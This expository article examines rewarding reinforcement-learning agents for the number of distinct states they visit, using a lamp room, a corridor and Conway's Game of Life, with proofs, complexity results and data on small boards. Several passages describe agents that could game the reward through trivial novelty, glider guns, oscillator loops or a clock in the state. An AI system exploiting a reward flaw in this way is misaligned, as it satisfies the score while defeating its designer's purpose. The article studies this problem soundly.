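# Rewarding agents for the number of distinct states they visit

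## The proposal to reward an agent for distinct states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designer attaches to events. The reward usually tracks success at a task, such as winning a game, but it can also track novelty. The simplest way to reward novelty is to give the program a point for each situation it reaches for the first time in a run. Researchers use rewards of this kind to get learning started where success at the task is rare. Others have suggested, more ambitiously, using this count of distinct situations as a simple numerical proxy for interesting behaviour in toy worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

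### Basic terms and a small example

The 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook describes a learner that can sense its surroundings to some extent, can act on them, and has a goal concerning them. The learner is the *agent* and everything else is the *environment*. At each step the agent takes an *action* and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks actions. The aim is a policy that maximizes total reward or, where chance plays a part, the expected total (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and its *horizon* is the number of steps it lasts.

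A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an *observation* is what the agent sees of it. In the framework of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an observation may leave out important facts about the state, while the state and the action alone determine what the environment does next. Two different states can look the same to the agent, so a designer has to decide whether to count states or observations.

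For example, an agent starts in one corner of a room with a lamp and a three-by-three grid of squares. At each step it can move to an adjacent square, stand still, or flip the lamp from any square. The episode lasts eight steps, and the task reward is one point for ending in the opposite corner. A state consists of the agent's square and whether the lamp is on, so the room has eighteen states. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, … , s₈, its *distinct-state count* is the size of the set {s₀, s₁, … , s₈}, so returning to a state does not increase the count.

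An agent that walks straight to the far corner and waits there gets the full task reward and a count of five. An agent that winds through all nine squares without touching the lamp also finishes in the far corner, with a count of nine. A third agent flips the lamp and then takes a step, four times over. It visits only five squares but also gets a count of nine. If the designer chose the count to make the agent explore the room, the lamp-flipping produces *trivial novelty*, which means new states that raise the count without serving its purpose. The designer could ignore the lamp and count only squares. This is a *state abstraction*, a rule that treats several states as the same when counting, and it works here because someone already knew that the lamp was irrelevant.

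The task reward in this example is *extrinsic*. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) characterises an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. The far corner is worth one point whatever the agent did on the way. The count is an *intrinsic reward*, computed from the agent's own experience. The same square with the same lamp setting earns a point on the second step and nothing on the sixth, if the agent has been there in between. Because the current state alone does not determine a move's reward, the agent also needs some record of where it has been to choose well.

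### Conway's Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970) introduced it to the readers of *Scientific American* in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A living cell with two or three living neighbours survives to the next generation. With fewer than two it dies of isolation, and with more than three it dies of overcrowding. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive. All these changes happen at once. The rules involve no chance, and the player makes no moves after setting out the starting pattern. The state is the list of living cells.

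Conway chose these rules after much experiment because he wanted it to be hard to predict what a population would do. No starting pattern should be easy to prove capable of growing for ever, though some should appear to do so, and some simple patterns should change for a long time before dying out, becoming static or entering a cycle. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five cells, shows how well he succeeded. When Gardner wrote, Conway had followed it for 460 generations without finding out how it would end. It settles down after 1,103 generations.

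Four kinds of pattern often come up in discussions of the count. A *still life* does not change from one generation to the next. The most common is the block, a square of four living cells. An *oscillator* returns to its starting form after a fixed number of generations, called its period. The blinker, a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, has period 2. The pulsar, a larger oscillator that Gardner showed, has period 3. A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears every four generations one cell further along a diagonal. A *glider gun* repeats like an oscillator but also produces a new glider at regular intervals.

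Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit and offered fifty dollars for a proof or a refutation. Gardner mentioned a gun, then only an idea, as one thing that would refute the conjecture. Bill Gosper's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed the prize in November 1970 with a working gun. It releases its first glider in the fifteenth generation and another every thirty generations after that.

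A board that contains only a block has a distinct-state count of one, however long it runs. A board with only a blinker has a count of two, and one with only a pulsar has a count of three. A single glider on an endless plane never repeats a board state because its position keeps changing, so it gets the highest possible score even though it repeats the same behavior.

### A question about flourishing

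Someone planning a reinforcement-learning environment based on the Game of Life asked an online forum how to reward the agent, which would change some of the cells at every step. The questioner could not find a simple reward without an obvious flaw. They also asked what flourishing would look like on the board if each living cell stood for a small unit of sentience, such as a person, a family or a planet.

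The most direct candidate was total life, a reward for the number of living cells. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019) used that score in a version of the Game of Life with player actions, where the player tries either to maximise the number of living cells or to reduce it to zero. The questioner objected that on an endless board a glider gun earns an unbounded score just by sending a stream of gliders into empty space. Restricting the board to a finite memory and rewarding density instead has a different problem. The questioner pointed to a pattern called a spacefiller, which spreads outwards and leaves a field of stripes behind it; an agent might find a way to keep the stripes and stop there. A penalty for static life would rule out the stripes but not oscillators. One that the questioner had in mind repeats every 177 generations, and another repeats every 312. An agent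 could build one of those and never incur the penalty, although the board would cycle through the same states for ever.

These were guesses about what an agent would find, based on patterns that human enthusiasts had already built. Earle (2020), in *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1*, tested the reward for total life by training agents on the Game of Life, as a side experiment to work on a city-building game. Each cell began alive with a probability of 20 per cent. At every step the agent brought one cell to life, the board advanced by one generation, and the reward was the number of living cells. The agents learned to work around the chaos on the board. They first laid rough branching paths across the board, then filled in the detail with stable structures in which no cells died or were born.

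Earle suspected that an agent might do better by setting off a calculated burst of growth, which would fill the board faster than placing cells one at a time. The trained agents did not do that, and the set-up gave them little reason to, because an agent that may add a cell in every generation doesn't need to rely on the board's own dynamics. Earle proposed allowing fewer placements. The trial is small and covers only one of the questioner's three rewards, but the agents had no room for a gun to fire into and produced something like wallpaper, which is close to the kind of thing the questioner feared.

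One respondent on the forum thought the questioner wanted a simple reward whose best outcome would be the most interesting one that did not feel like cheating. The respondent suggested maximising the number of unique states that occur before the board starts to loop, perhaps on a finite board so that an agent could not exploit the reward by using glider guns to produce technically infinite variety. The respondent was unsure what this would produce, but thought it might be continuous novelty or the longest possible loop.

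Another respondent proposed nearly the same idea, called maximum variation, in which the score rises with the number of distinct states that a finite board goes through in a finite time. The idea appealed partly because the best solutions could look very different depending on the board's size and shape and the time allowed. One reader found this elegant but worried that it would lead to something boring and disordered, then dropped the worry after playing with the Game of Life for a bit. That experience is weak reassurance, because it shows only what boards do when a person nudges them or leaves them alone, and an agent trained to raise the score may search in places where nobody playing for fun would. The questioner was willing to build a first version that rewarded novel states and see what happened.

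A respondent who distrusted short formulas gave a rival answer. The designer first writes a list of at least ten structures they consider good, such as gliders, glider guns and other interesting shapes. The designer then scores each type by the number of instances and how long they last, on a large but finite board and over a long but finite time, and multiplies these scores together. Multiplying rather than adding makes the total zero if any type is missing, so an agent cannot succeed by mass-producing only the easiest shape.

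The respondent called the answer inelegant but defended it by arguing that value is complex. Nobody expects a simple rule to specify flourishing in the real world, the respondent argued, so there is no reason to expect one for the Game of Life. On this view, flourishing mixes order with disorder. It requires lasting structures, like people and societies, that differ from one another and recombine in new ways. The distinct-state count has no term for order, which a list of structures at least includes.

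The questioner objected that the list limits variety to shapes the designer thought of beforehand, whereas the appeal of an agent was that it might discover something new. The questioner also objected that searching the whole board for every listed shape at every step could take too much computation. The respondent thought both points were good but neither was fatal. An agent would have to be inventive just to build so many structures without letting them collide, and a program could check random regions at random times. The respondent also conceded that an agent might game the list with a dense grid of the listed shapes, but doubted that anyone could construct such a grid.

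The two answers differ in where they use the designer's judgement. A designer who writes a list states preferences openly and has to accept its gaps, while one who uses the count states almost none and is betting that a board that keeps changing will also be worth looking at. That might be true in the Game of Life, where long-lasting change often comes with gliders and intricate collisions, but the definition of the count doesn't guarantee it.

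### Two uses and two readings

Most evidence about novelty rewards comes from work that uses the state count, or a related measure, to help an agent explore, which is a different purpose from the one in the forum question. An agent that has never reached the reward in the far corner of a large maze has no task reward to learn from. A *novelty bonus*, an intrinsic reward for reaching new or rarely visited states, gives it a reason to keep going. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to combine the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, a weighted sum in which a coefficient λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Researchers judge such a bonus by how well the agent ends up doing the task, so time wasted on a lamp is a minor problem if the agent still finds the corner.

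The forum proposal makes the count of distinct states the agent's only goal, with no task reward, so a high score from trivial novelty counts as complete success. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers "reward-free" methods, which also give the agent no task reward. Some of these simply maximise how much of the space the agent covers. But researchers often use them with a later task in mind, since what the agent learns while exploring may serve other goals. Evidence that coverage helps with later tasks therefore only indirectly supports the idea that coverage is worth having for its own sake.

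The two uses also tend to need different memories. *Episodic novelty* is measured against the current episode only, so the record is wiped at each restart, as counting the distinct states in a single run requires. *Lifelong novelty* is measured against everything the agent has met in training. An excellent run therefore stops receiving a lifelong bonus once the agent has repeated it often enough. That suits exploration, but it means the bonus makes no sense as a score for how good a run was.

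The proposal is also ambiguous about what the agent is allowed to do. On one reading, it chooses a starting pattern and then lets the board run. Each generation depends only on the last, so the first repeated state begins an endless loop, and the count is the number of generations before that repeat. The respondent's phrase about states that happen before looping fits this reading. The agent must then search for long-lived starting patterns like the R-pentomino. A seven-cell pattern called the acorn lasts even longer, taking 5,206 generations to settle, but the figures for both patterns assume an unbounded plane and may not hold on a small board.

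On the other reading, the agent edits the board at every step, as the questioner had planned. A repeated state no longer has to start a loop, because the agent can change a cell so that a different state follows. If it can rewrite the whole board each time, Conway's rules hardly matter, and it can run through new configurations in order, like an odometer. If it can change only one cell per step, the rules amplify some of its edits and wipe out others, and it has to learn which.

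Existing environments differ in how they let agents edit the board. Earle's agents could only bring cells to life, one per step, anywhere on the board. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which another participant in the forum discussion brought up, the agent is on the grid and freezes the cells around it, so that they neither die nor come alive. That environment tests whether an agent can avoid disrupting its surroundings without being told to, and the questioner judged it not quite what the plan called for. The agents of *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) move over a grid, sense the cells around them and alter the one in the centre to bring the local density of living cells to a target. They learned to approach the target when the grid was otherwise passive, but succeeded only partly or not at all when it followed rules of its own. None of these agents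 was rewarded for counting states, but the last result suggests that an agent allowed to edit an active board may not be able to steer it.

Whether the count is a good reward thus depends on three questions that arguing over example patterns cannot settle. The first is what the count literally rewards once the horizon is fixed. The second is whether a finite board and a finite time prevent the gaming that the forum respondents hoped to prevent, or only change its form. The third is whether real agents would collect trivial novelty whenever it is available, fail to find it, or pick up something better along the way.

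## What can be proved about counting states over a finite horizon

Over a horizon of H steps an agent passes through H + 1 states, including the one it starts in, so its distinct-state count is

C = |{s₀, s₁, … , s_H}|

An agent's score over H steps is at least 1 and at most the smaller of H + 1 and R, where R is the number of different states it could reach within H steps. An agent that never leaves its starting state scores 1. No agent can score more than H + 1 because it is in only one state at a time.

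The number of steps and the number of states both limit the count, and what it can measure depends on which limit is tighter. In the room with the lamp, the agent had eight steps and eighteen states, so it could visit at most nine states, including the starting one. Both the agent that toured the room and the agent that kept flipping the lamp reached that maximum. When states greatly outnumber steps, as on a Life board of only 25 cells, which has more than 33 million configurations, every trajectory without a repeat gets the same maximum score, so the count cannot rank them. If there are far more steps than states, the agent must revisit some states, and a full score shows only that it reached every state in time. Between these extremes, the agent has to choose which states to leave out.

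### Paying for first visits

The count C is defined over a whole episode, but most reinforcement learning algorithms use a reward at every step. The designer can therefore give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it enters a state for the first time in the episode, and 0 otherwise. Each visited state has exactly one first visit, so the rewards add up to C. If the starting state earns nothing, the total is C − 1, which ranks trajectories in the same order.

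*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that several exploration methods contain a term of this kind without presenting it as central. NovelD multiplies another measure of novelty by a factor that is 1 on the first visit to a state in an episode and 0 afterwards. RIDE and AGAC use 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state during the episode, so repeat visits still earn something. The paper's own method reduces, in the simplest case, to a bonus of 1/N.

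These softer bonuses do not add up to the number of distinct states visited, and they can rank two runs in the opposite order. Under 1/N, a run that spreads twelve visits evenly over four states earns 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 7.33 points. A run that makes eight visits to one state and one visit to each of four others earns about 6.72, even though it visits more states.

### A corridor with a short end and a long end

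Suppose an agent stands in a corridor of fourteen cells, with three cells to its left and ten to its right. It moves one cell per step, and the state is the cell it occupies. If it goes *a* cells to the left, then turns round and finishes *b* cells to the right of the start, it takes 2*a* + *b* steps and visits 1 + *a* + *b* cells. Each cell on the left adds two steps, one out and one back, while each cell on the right adds one. If the agent went right first, each cell on the longer side would add two steps instead, and in this corridor that never gives a higher count.

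With ten steps or fewer, the agent can do no better than walk right without turning round, though with three or fewer, walking left is just as good. With eleven steps, two routes tie at eleven cells. The agent can walk to the right-hand end and waste the last step, or it can visit one cell on the left first and stop one cell short of the right-hand end. With twelve steps, it does best to visit one cell on the left and then all ten on the right, which makes twelve cells including the starting cell. Reaching the second cell on the left takes two more steps and reaching the third takes another two, so the agent can visit all fourteen cells in sixteen steps.

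The right first move thus depends on how much time the agent has, even when the start, the corridor and the reward are the same. An agent that moves to any new neighbouring cell without looking further ahead has no basis for choosing a direction, because both neighbours are new. If it has sixteen steps and goes right, it reaches the end after ten steps, having visited eleven cells. The remaining six steps are too few to get back past the start and reach new cells.

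Discounting can also change which plan is best. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more. The discounted sum of first-visit points no longer equals C, because it depends on when the agent reaches each state as well as on how many it reaches. With γ = 0.9 and sixteen steps, walking straight to the right earns about 6.86, since every step reaches a new cell until the corridor ends. Covering the whole corridor earns about 6.55, because the three steps back from the left-hand end delay the ten cells on the right. An agent maximizing the discounted sum therefore prefers eleven cells to fourteen. The full tour earns more only when γ is above roughly 0.92.

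In *Approximation Algorithms for Orienteering and Discounted-Reward TSP*, Blum, Chawla and colleagues treat hard length limits and discounting as separate problems. In the orienteering problem, a path through a graph collects a reward at each node, and the path's length has a hard limit. The discounted problem, which they designed with robot navigation in mind, has no length limit, but the rewards shrink with time. They give an algorithm for each that always comes within a constant factor of the best possible total. The version with the hard limit is the relevant one for counting distinct states over a finite horizon, and a training algorithm that discounts by default solves a different problem.

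### Bonuses, penalties and the option to stop

A designer can also penalize repeated observations instead of rewarding new ones. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents, which tend to get stuck repeating actions that fail. The agent loses c points each time it receives an observation that has already appeared in the episode.

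When episode length is fixed, penalizing repeated observations is equivalent to rewarding coverage. Suppose an episode contains L observations, of which D are repeats, and each repeat incurs a penalty c. The number of distinct observations is C = L − D, so the total penalty is cD = c(L − C). Since L is the same for every episode, maximizing C minimizes the penalty. In the corridor, sixteen steps give 17 observations. Walking right and then pacing about produces six repeats, while the full tour produces three. The full tour therefore has both the lower penalty (3c rather than 6c) and the higher count (14 rather than 11).

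The proof applies only to undiscounted totals over episodes of fixed length. The expression −c(L − C) equals cC − cL, which gives a bonus of c for each distinct observation and a penalty of c for every observation, including repeats. The total penalty is constant when L is fixed, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions, but it gives an agent that can end the episode a reason to do so.

If the agent in the corridor can stop at any time, up to sixteen steps, the first-visit bonus never rewards it for stopping early, because the count cannot fall. It does best by completing the full tour. Under the penalty, the full tour incurs 3c, while walking to the right-hand end and stopping incurs nothing, so the agent will not repeat three cells to reach three new ones. Stopping before the first move also incurs no penalty, so the agent has no positive reason to move at all.

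A task reward changes this, but the two schemes still favor different behavior. Suppose the right-hand end is an exit that ends the episode and gives 2 points, with one point per new cell under the bonus and c = 1 under the penalty. Under the bonus, going straight to the exit scores 13 points and touring the left-hand side first scores 16, so the agent takes the tour. Under the penalty, the direct route scores 2 and the tour scores −1, so the agent goes straight to the exit. Dupty and colleagues train on tasks where episodes vary in length and the agent has a job to finish, so an implicit penalty on time does little harm and may help. If the count is the only goal, as in the forum proposal, an agent that can end its own run should get the bonus rather than the penalty.

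### Coverage and evenness

Much of the theory of exploration concerns *visitation entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its visits across states, rather than the number of distinct states it visits. If a fraction pᵢ of the visits goes to state i, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is zero when the agent stays in one state and log₂ n when it divides its visits equally among n states.

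Dupty and colleagues prove that an episode with L observations and D repeats has an entropy of at most log(L − D) and at least log L − ((D + 1)/L) log(D + 1). With eight observations and four repeats, those bounds are 2 and about 1.55 bits. A run that visits four states twice each reaches the upper bound, while a run that visits one state five times and three others once each reaches the lower bound, although both have a count of 4.

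Both bounds rise as repeats fall, and they reach their highest value, log L, only when there are no repeats. A run without repeats therefore maximises both the number of distinct states and the entropy. When runs do contain repeats, the two measures can rank them differently. Twelve visits spread evenly over four states have an entropy of 2 bits, while twelve visits to five states, eight of them to one state, cover more states but have an entropy of only about 1.58 bits.

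Entropy and the state count also treat repeat visits differently. Visiting a new state always increases the entropy of the visits so far, as Dupty and colleagues show, but returning to a rarely visited state can increase it too. After the lopsided run above, a second visit to one of the three less-visited states raises the entropy from about 1.55 to 1.66 bits and leaves the count at 4. An entropy reward therefore gives an agent that has visited every state a reason to keep moving among them, while a count reward does not. Because of this difference, a theorem about one measure may not hold for the other.

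### How hard the best plan is to find

The corridor is easy to solve because the visited cells always form one unbroken stretch. In most environments, the agent must choose among many mutually exclusive routes. If the environment is deterministic, it can be represented as a graph with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, and maximising the count is an orienteering problem. *Approximation Algorithms for Orienteering with Time Windows* (Chekuri and Korula, 2007) defines this problem as finding a walk, within a time limit, that visits as many distinct nodes as possible. The walk may revisit nodes, but each counts only once. The paper's main version also fixes where the walk must end. It lists as a special case the version in which the walk can end anywhere, which fits an agent that only collects states.

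Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for every graph in polynomial time unless P = NP. For an agent that makes one move per step, computing the maximum over n − 1 steps would determine whether the agent can visit all n states in that time. This is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

Approximate answers are easier to compute. An algorithm has an approximation factor of α if its score is always at least the best possible score divided by α. For undirected graphs, where the agent can reverse every move, Chekuri and Korula cite a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of 2 + ε for any positive ε, which guarantees almost half the maximum. *Orienteering (with Time Windows) on Restricted Graph Classes* (2024) still gives this as the best known factor for general undirected graphs, and improves it to 1 + ε for graphs that are close to trees in a formal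 sense. For directed graphs, where some moves are irreversible, Chekuri and Korula report a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor grows with the square of the logarithm of the best possible score.

The count also belongs to a wider family of rewards with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodular*. A function f that assigns a value to sets is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

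f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B), whenever B contains everything in A.

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues studied agents with rewards of this kind in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They described a trajectory as a set of pairs, each containing a time step and a state, and dropped the time steps before computing the reward so that each state counts once. Being in cell 2 at step 9 therefore adds one point only if the agent has not already visited that cell. The family also includes rewards that a plain count cannot express, such as the area of a forest that a drone has photographed, where photographs from neighbouring positions overlap.

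Prajapat and colleagues prove that, for this family, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly the logarithm of the best score, so none can guarantee any constant fraction of that score. This holds even when the environment is deterministic. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP without error in *quasi-polynomial* time. A quasi-polynomial running time is one like n raised to the power of log n, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

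Their proof connects the problem to submodular orienteering, in which a walk of limited length collects a submodular reward, and then to the group Steiner problem. The group Steiner problem asks for the tree with the smallest total edge weight that connects a starting node to at least one member of each of several groups, and earlier work had shown that this is very hard to approximate. With a good planner for submodular rewards, one could reward the planner for each group it reaches, delete the groups it has covered, run it again, and join the walks. The walks would soon cover every group, with a total weight closer to the minimum than the earlier result allows.

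The reward in that proof counts the nodes visited in each group only up to a quota, unlike the plain count, which has no quotas. The theorem therefore shows that some submodular rewards are this hard, but not that the distinct-state count is one of them. Under the same assumption, the count is easier than submodular rewards in general on undirected graphs, because the logarithmic barrier applies to them there, while the count can be approximated within a factor of 2 + ε. The theorem does not settle whether the count is also easier on directed graphs. Maximising the count exactly is NP-hard on both kinds of graph.

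The proof is relevant to one way of repairing the count. If the groups do not overlap and each has a quota of one, the reward is the number of different groups the agent has visited, which is a distinct-state count under a state abstraction. Counting squares and ignoring the lamp is one such abstraction, and it makes planning simpler. But if a designer chooses groups whose members are scattered across the environment, the agent has to work out which member of each group to visit. The problem may then become as hard as the theorem describes, so a better definition of novelty can be harder to optimise.

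Algorithms for submodular rewards have also improved. In *A Recursive Greedy Algorithm for Walks in Directed Graphs* (2005), Chekuri and Pál gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for deterministic submodular orienteering with an approximation factor that is logarithmic, close to the best the theorem permits. For stochastic environments, the best general guarantee was a factor of O(H), which grows in proportion to the horizon. That guarantee is trivial for the distinct-state count, because an agent that stands still already scores 1 out of a possible H + 1.

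*Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes via LP-Based Submodular Orienteering* (Rohwedder and Zenklusen, 2026) reduced the factor to O(log H) in quasi-polynomial time and to O(H^ε), for any positive ε, in polynomial time. The algorithm solves a linear program whose variables stand for the probability that the path contains particular small sets of states. It then builds the path at random, conditioning some of its choices only on states already fixed earlier in the path, so it yields a policy that an agent can follow. Earlier algorithms of this type fixed the middle of a path first and then filled in both halves, which an agent cannot do because it must act before it knows its future.

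Rohwedder and Zenklusen study planning rather than learning, since they assume that the agent knows all the transition probabilities in advance. The running times also grow with the number of states, which doubles with every cell added to a Life board. The hardness results cover the worst case, and many environments are as easy as the corridor.

Prajapat and colleagues offer a practical training method that rewards the agent at each step for how much that step adds to the total. When the total is the number of distinct states visited, this reward is again the first-visit bonus. Their general guarantee for the method depends on how far the value of an item can fall once the agent has other items. A second visit to a state adds nothing, which is the extreme case, and the guarantee is then empty. This obvious way of training an agent to maximise the count may still work well, but the result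 does not guarantee it.

### What the agent has to remember

In the sixteen-step tour of the corridor, the agent crosses the cell to the left of the start twice. It must go left the first time and right the second. A *stationary* policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state, cannot do both reliably. If it always goes left from that cell, the agent never gets back to the start, and if it always goes right, the agent never reaches the two cells beyond it. If it chooses at random, the agent will sometimes turn round too soon and sometimes too late.

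*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) makes the same point with an example of two rooms. The agent starts between them and has just enough time to visit everything once. A policy without memory can do no better than choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. If it chooses each room with equal probability, it explores perfectly by the standard of average behavior, because it spends equal time in both rooms over many episodes. But in half of those episodes it goes through the same room twice and never visits the other.

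Earlier work maximised the entropy of an agent's visits pooled over infinitely many episodes. It concluded that memory was unnecessary, because a suitably randomised policy without memory can match any policy with memory on that objective. Mutti and colleagues instead measured the entropy within each episode and then averaged over episodes. Under their objective, some deterministic policy that remembers the whole episode is always optimal, and in general it does better than any policy without memory. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard. Their theorems are about entropy, but the two-room example also applies to the number of distinct states, which is likewise scored one episode at a time.

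Prajapat and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, some policy that ignores the past does as well as any other. Their policy can depend on the time step, which explains why this result sounds like the opposite of the previous one. When nothing is random, the best plan is a fixed list of actions, so an agent that knows the time can follow it without remembering where it has been. In the two rooms, it goes left at step 0 and right at the step when it returns to the middle. In the corridor, it turns round at step 3.

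When the environment is random, an agent may not be able to infer from the time step which room it has visited. Suppose a random push sends the agent into one of the two rooms at the start, and it returns to the middle at the same step either way. An agent with only a clock then picks the unvisited room at most half the time, while an agent that remembers the push always picks it. Mutti and colleagues ran numerical tests with three states and horizons of nine or ten steps. They used stationary policies, so their results on a simplified version of the two rooms show the loss from having neither memory nor a clock. They report similar results for policies with a clock when the environment is stochastic.

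A policy that needs no memory may exist and still be hard to learn. Prajapat and colleagues trained agents in a simulated building with two rooms joined by a corridor, where the horizon was just long enough to cover both rooms. The environment was deterministic, so in principle an agent needed to know only its current state and the time. The agent without access to its history mainly explored one side, while the agent that tracked its history learned to explore both. The practical benefit of memory seems to vary with the environment, since in another test, where the agent collected items on a grid and one action in ten was random, the agent without the history did only slightly worse.

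A full record takes a lot of memory. For the count, the agent can forget the order of its visits, but it must know which states it has seen. The room with the lamp has eighteen states, so there are up to 18 × 2¹⁷, or about 2.4 million, combinations of the current state and the set of visited states. In the corridor, the agent needs only its own position and the furthest cell it has reached on each side. Rohwedder and Zenklusen show that a policy can also do well with little memory in general, since each decision of their O(log H) policy depends on only O(log H) past states.

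### When the clock is part of the state

If an agent benefits from seeing the clock, a designer might add the time to the state description, which is harmless as long as the count ignores the time. If the count includes it, the first cell at step 5 and the first cell at step 6 are different states, so no state can occur twice and every trajectory has H + 1 distinct states. Every policy is then optimal, even one that stands still. The penalty for repeats also fails, because there are no repeats. This is why Prajapat and colleagues remove the time steps before they compute a reward on states, even though their policies can use them.

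The mistake is easy to make because designers often count whatever the agent observes. Henaff and colleagues ran NovelD on MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. MiniHack's observations include a time counter, which made every observation in an episode unique. The first-visit factor was therefore always 1 and could not distinguish new places from old ones. The method failed completely on the two tasks they show. When they counted only the agent's position, it solved the task that involved moving through several rooms but still failed the other.

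Like a clock, a running total of moves or a log that lengthens with each action makes every state new. So does any other part of the state that never repeats a value. The designer has to find and exclude such features before the count can measure anything the agent does.

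## What a finite board changes

One forum respondent suggested a finite board as a defence against glider guns. Such a board does eventually run out of new states, provided nobody changes it after the start.

### Why a closed board must repeat

An n by n board has 2^(n²) possible states, since each cell is either alive or dead. A run of 2^(n²) steps passes through 2^(n²) + 1 states, so some state must occur twice. On an untouched board, the first repeat starts a loop. The *recurrence time*, the number of steps after which a closed, finite, deterministic system must have begun to repeat, is therefore at most 2^(n²).

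A run on an untouched board starts with a *transient*, a stretch of states that never come back, and ends in a loop. Some runs, such as that of a blinker, have no transient. If the transient has μ states and the loop has λ, the distinct-state count over H steps is

C = min(H + 1, μ + λ)

The upper limit of 2^(n²) states soon becomes too large to matter as the board grows. At a million steps a second, a computer would need 34 seconds to go through as many states as a 5 × 5 board has, 19 hours for a 6 × 6 board, and almost 18 years for a 7 × 7 board. An 8 × 8 board has about 1.8 × 10^19 configurations, which would take some 584,000 years. On boards of that size or larger, the horizon limits how many distinct states an agent that keeps editing the board can visit.

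An untouched board usually starts to repeat much sooner, because many configurations in Life have the same successor. For example, a lone live cell dies, so all n² configurations with one live cell on an n by n board lead directly to the empty board. A single run can contain at most one of them.

### How long small boards run

Most work on small boards uses a *torus*, a board where a pattern that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. Kagey (2017), in *Longest non-repeating Game of Life on an n X n torus*, lists the longest runs that end in a fixed pattern. Counting the starting and final states, they have 2, 2, 3 and 10 states for boards from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4. On the 3 × 3 board, where every cell neighbours every other, the three states are a row of three living cells, a full board, and an empty board after every cell dies of overcrowding.

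In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) looked at loops instead. Starting with a single block, they changed one cell and let the board settle into a still life or a repeating pattern. They repeated this with each new pattern until they had every settled pattern that such changes could produce.

| Board | Configurations | Longest run into a fixed pattern (Kagey) | Longest period reached from a block (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas) |
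|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3.4 × 10^7 | 52 | 4 |
| 6 × 6 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 91 | 24 |
| 7 × 7 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 224 | 28 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.8 × 10^19 | not listed | 132 |
| 9 × 9 | 2.4 × 10^24 | not listed | 36 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.3 × 10^30 | not listed | 220 |

Long periods are rare, and even they are short compared with the number of configurations. Of the 513,875 settled patterns that Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found on the 10 × 10 board, all but 75 had a period of 1 or 2. Their search missed patterns that can't be reached from a block by changing one cell at a time. One example is a glider on a 5 × 5 torus, which has a period of 20, five times the longest in the table.

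For larger boards, the evidence comes from random starting patterns. *The Maximal Lifespan of Patterns in Conway's Game of Life*, a blog post, reports results for 175,000 of them on a 20 × 20 torus, each with 37.5 per cent of its cells alive. Half settled within 164 generations, the average was 210, and the longest took 2,092. Another post on the same blog, *Longevity in Conway's Game of Life Revisited*, reports a pattern that lasted 2,169 generations. A 20 × 20 board has about 2.6 × 10^120 configurations, so the sample covers almost none of them, and a trained agent might find much longer runs.

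*Output-Space Search* (Materzok, 2026), which trains a language model to write programs that lay out starting boards, reports a similar pattern on a 16 × 16 torus. The longest runs lasted hundreds of generations, and most of them ended in a cycle of period 1 or 2. On boards like these, an agent that only chooses the starting pattern would get most of its score from the transient, unless it found a way to build a long loop.

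### Cheap ways to a high count

A lone glider is the simplest long loop. It moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so on an n by n torus it returns to its starting position after 4n generations. Its four different shapes each appear in n positions, giving 4n distinct states. This holds on any square torus at least five cells wide, because the glider always fits in a 3 × 3 square, leaving at least two empty rows and columns, enough to keep it from touching itself around the edge. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas give the period as 8n in one sentence, but this appears to be a slip, since their table lists 24 for the 6 × 6 board.

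On a rectangular torus of m by n cells, the glider's period is four times the least common multiple of m and n, as Vidunas and Vaicekauskas point out. The glider therefore scores only 80 on a 20 × 20 board. Adding one column raises the score to 1,680, although the glider behaves the same way.

Oscillators can score higher if the board has room for several. If the two the questioner mentioned, with periods of 177 and 312, are placed so that no cell borders both, neither affects the other. The board then repeats only when both are back in their starting forms at the same time, which first happens after the least common multiple of their periods. Since 177 = 3 × 59 and 312 = 3 × 104, and 59 and 104 have no common factor, the two oscillators together score 3 × 59 × 104 = 18,408, compared with 177 and 312 on separate boards.

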